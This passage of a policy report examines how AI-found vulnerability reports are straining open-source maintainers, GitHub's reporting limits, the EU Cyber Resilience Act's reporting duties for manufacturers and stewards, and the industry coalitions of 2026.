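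Defenders can use such a tool too. A company that maintains an older version of a program could find fixes it needs to copy, even those without a CVE. However, defenders have to test the fix and install it on every system, while an attacker needs only one unpatched system.

Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, responded more drastically by closing its source code. This prevents attackers from watching new commits or scanning new code. But anyone who copied the old code can still search it for flaws that remain in the product, and attackers can test a running service without seeing its code. Closing the source helps even less for software that customers install themselves. Commenters on Hacker News noted that attackers have long compared old and new versions of compiled programs to find what changed, and can now ask a language model to do it. Others replied that companies can at least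 make compiled code harder to read.

A company that closes its source also loses free help from outside researchers and scanning programmes. That trade-off might be reasonable for a hosted service with a good security team, but it would make little sense for a library that other people need to read, modify and build on.

### How many reports arrive

Private vulnerability reports on GitHub rose from about 550 a week in January 2026 to more than 3,000 a week for most of May, according to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026). At the end of November, Evans wrote in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (2026) that researchers were using the private channel at "record scale".

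By spring, more than 1.7 million repositories had enabled the channel. At 3,000 reports a week, the average repository would get one about every 11 years, but reports are spread very unevenly. OpenSSL's security inbox went from around nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. In comments quoted by Willison (2026), Craig-Wood wrote that rclone received about 20 reports in its first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month. About 75% of that month's reports contained something worth examining, so better filtering would still have left about 30 to examine.

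GitHub now takes three or four weeks to assign a CVE number, up from two or three days, so Craig-Wood publishes fixes before they have one. Until the number is assigned, attackers can read the fix, but companies that check their software against lists of CVEs may not know they need it.

In October, GitHub limited how many private reports one account can file per day, both to a single repository and across the site. Maintainers can also cap the daily total from all reporters and exempt people they trust. *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) notes that the limits don't test whether a report is valid. If junk reports use up a repository's daily quota, GitHub could turn away a critical report from someone who isn't exempt. Maintainers who set a low limit should offer another way to report emergencies.

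The number of CVEs fixed in each Linux kernel release has also grown. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that a typical release used to fix about 500. The number passed 1,000 with Linux 7.0 and 1,500 with 7.2, and was on course to pass 2,000 with 7.3. Kernel developers assign CVEs to almost any fix that might affect security, so most of these are not emergencies. They fix flaws quickly and expect users to install every stable update rather than pick out the fixes that matter.

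That approach suits companies that can update often, but it still takes maintainers' time. Jakub Kicinski estimated that one third to one half of the 648 networking patches in one development cycle were low-priority changes prompted by AI. The growth in CVEs also helps anyone watching for unannounced fixes. Assuming about 15,000 changes per release, the share that fix a CVE has risen from around 3% to as much as 13%, leaving far fewer irrelevant commits to sort through for each useful one.

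### Who has duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, including software. The European Commission published guidance on it on 27 July 2026. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means (Thomas Murray, 2026).

| Group | Who belongs to it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Those who develop a product, or have it developed, and supply it commercially under their own name | Secure design, vulnerability handling, updates and reporting |
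| Open-source software stewards | Organisations, other than manufacturers, that systematically support open-source software intended for commercial use | A security policy, some reporting, and cooperation with authorities |
| Non-commercial developers | People who publish or contribute to open-source software outside any business | None |

A company that sells routers containing curl is a manufacturer. A foundation like Apache, which passes scan results privately to its projects' committees, would probably count as a steward. The definition DLA Piper quotes covers only legal persons, such as foundations and companies, so an individual volunteer can't be a steward.

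The line between a hobby and a business is less clear. CRA Experts' *Open source and the CRA* describes a project as safe if it has no revenue, paid support, sponsored roadmap or commercial licence. A maintainer can also sell consultancy separately without bringing freely available software under the Act, according to Sorena, whose explanation relies on a March draft of the guidance. But a special edition available only to paying customers does fall under the Act.

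The Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains that the final guidance doesn't clearly exempt organisations that give only incidental support. A company that donates scans probably isn't a steward, because the definition covers only organisations that also ensure the software remains viable. Even so, a cautious legal department might prefer a one-off donation to the steady help that maintainers need.

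### What companies must report and how fast

Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. They report through a single EU platform, which sends the report to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Jones Day (2026), manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

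Suppose a camera maker learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers are using a flaw in its product. It must send the early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The final report is due within two weeks of a patch being ready. The company must also tell affected users. If the flaw is in an open-source library, the library's volunteer maintainer has none of these deadlines, but may well get urgent emails from companies that do.

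Stewards must also report active exploitation, to the extent that they are involved in developing the software, but they face no fines. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) gives September 2026 as the start date for their duty as well. That date is debatable because Article 24, which extends reporting to stewards, is not among the provisions that took effect early.

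Most of the other rules apply from 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Manufacturers will then have to supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, test them regularly and fix vulnerabilities without delay. Fines for breaking the main rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Does an AI finding trigger a duty?

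An unreviewed AI finding doesn't trigger the reporting duty by itself. Under the Act, a vulnerability is actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. Neither a security firm's confirmation nor a working exploit that an agent ran in a sandbox is such evidence. Even if all 37,966 of Anthropic's candidates were real and critical, that alone wouldn't create a duty to report any of them.

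An AI agent's finding can lead a company to evidence of an attack. For example, a report about a login flaw might prompt the company to search its logs and discover that a stranger had used the flaw to read customers' files. According to Jones Day, the guidance treats a manufacturer as aware once an initial assessment has given it reasonable certainty of active exploitation. The reporting deadlines would therefore run from that point, not from when the AI report arrived. Failed attempts, like most probes of websites, would not be enough.

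This rule gives companies a reason not to examine the reports they receive, since a company that never reads them may never become reasonably certain of anything. The rules that apply from December 2027 will make ignoring reports harder to defend. A company that has reproduced a flaw clearly knows about it, and can't lawfully start selling a new product with that flaw if attackers could exploit it in practice.

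The Act is less clear about a company with 500 unread candidate vulnerabilities from a scanner, because it defines "exploitable" but not "known". Treating every candidate as known would punish companies for scanning, since many candidates are wrong, but if a candidate only became known once someone read it, companies would benefit from leaving the queue alone. A sensible compromise would be to ask whether the company had a reasonable time to check the candidate, with less time allowed for those that the scanner rated critical and could reproduce.

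### Relying on a scan of someone else's code

A manufacturer is responsible for its whole product, including open-source components. From December 2027, Article 13(5) of the Act will require it to exercise due diligence when it chooses and integrates those components. A recent scan can be part of that diligence, but a clean result is not enough, because even a good agent may miss a large share of flaws. The manufacturer is also unlikely to recover the cost of a missed flaw from anyone else, because open-source licences and scanning services' terms disclaim liability.

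Article 13(6) requires a company that identifies a vulnerability in a component of its product to tell whoever maintains the component and to deal with the flaw in the product. If the company has written a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation. It doesn't have to pay the maintainers, who are free to reject the fix.

The Act's duty to report vulnerabilities to maintainers should bring projects more patches, but it may also bring more duplicate reports. If 300 manufacturers scan the same library with the same model, its maintainer could get 300 reports of one flaw. Companies can't easily check for earlier reports, because those under embargo aren't public. They can at least reproduce a finding before sending it, since the Act doesn't require them to report suspected vulnerabilities.

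Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source components, worries that companies with better scanners than the projects they depend on will keep their repairs in "a private patch stream". Article 13(6) should limit this for manufacturers, but it doesn't cover a company that only uses a library internally. Quincy Castro of the security company Chainguard told Poireault that banks had used frontier models to find vulnerabilities they were "not equipped to fix". Such a bank could patch its own copy without telling the project, although it would have to reapply the patch after every update.

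Even a prompt fix may take a long time to reach users. Each component in an application needs its own patch and release, in sequence (paper for the Association for Computing Machinery, summarised in Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). If a flaw is three components deep and each project takes two weeks to publish a release, the application's maker waits six weeks before starting its own update.

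### The coalitions of 2026

Companies announced at least five joint efforts in 2026 to get open-source vulnerabilities fixed faster, according to Poireault.

| Initiative | Led by | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Project Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | May |
| Athena | Chainguard | June |
| Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance | FINOS, the Linux Foundation's forum for finance | June |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | June |
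| Open Secure AI Alliance | Nvidia | July |

In July, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to build a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. A clearinghouse could merge duplicate reports from different sources before maintainers see them, which no single company's scanner can do. But if several clearinghouses operated without coordinating, maintainers would receive duplicates again.

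Akrites has the broadest membership. *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Red Hat and JPMorganChase among Akrites' backers, along with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models produce many of the findings. Lightwell has far more money, with $5 billion in backing. But Red Hat describes Lightwell's mission as meeting the needs of the company's enterprise customers, so a small library that none of those customers use is unlikely to benefit much.

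Open-source funding was already uneven. The Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while Apache took in $2.4 million, less than 1% as much. TNW points out that donated model credits do little to correct this, because projects need people to use the credits.

Chainguard's *The Maintainer of Last Resort* proposes a team that would step in when a project's maintainers can't fix a serious flaw. The team would patch its own copy of the project, publish it and hand the work back when the maintainers returned. This addresses the shortage of people more directly than another scanner would. The team would at first patch only the latest version of each package to keep the workload manageable. Chainguard admits this is "almost definitely insufficient" because many important systems run older versions.

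An attacker could also exploit the handover by claiming to be a returning maintainer. In a similar attack in 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan planted a backdoor in the compression project xz after gaining a maintainer's trust. Chainguard therefore wants projects to have written rules for the handover in advance, including a review period.
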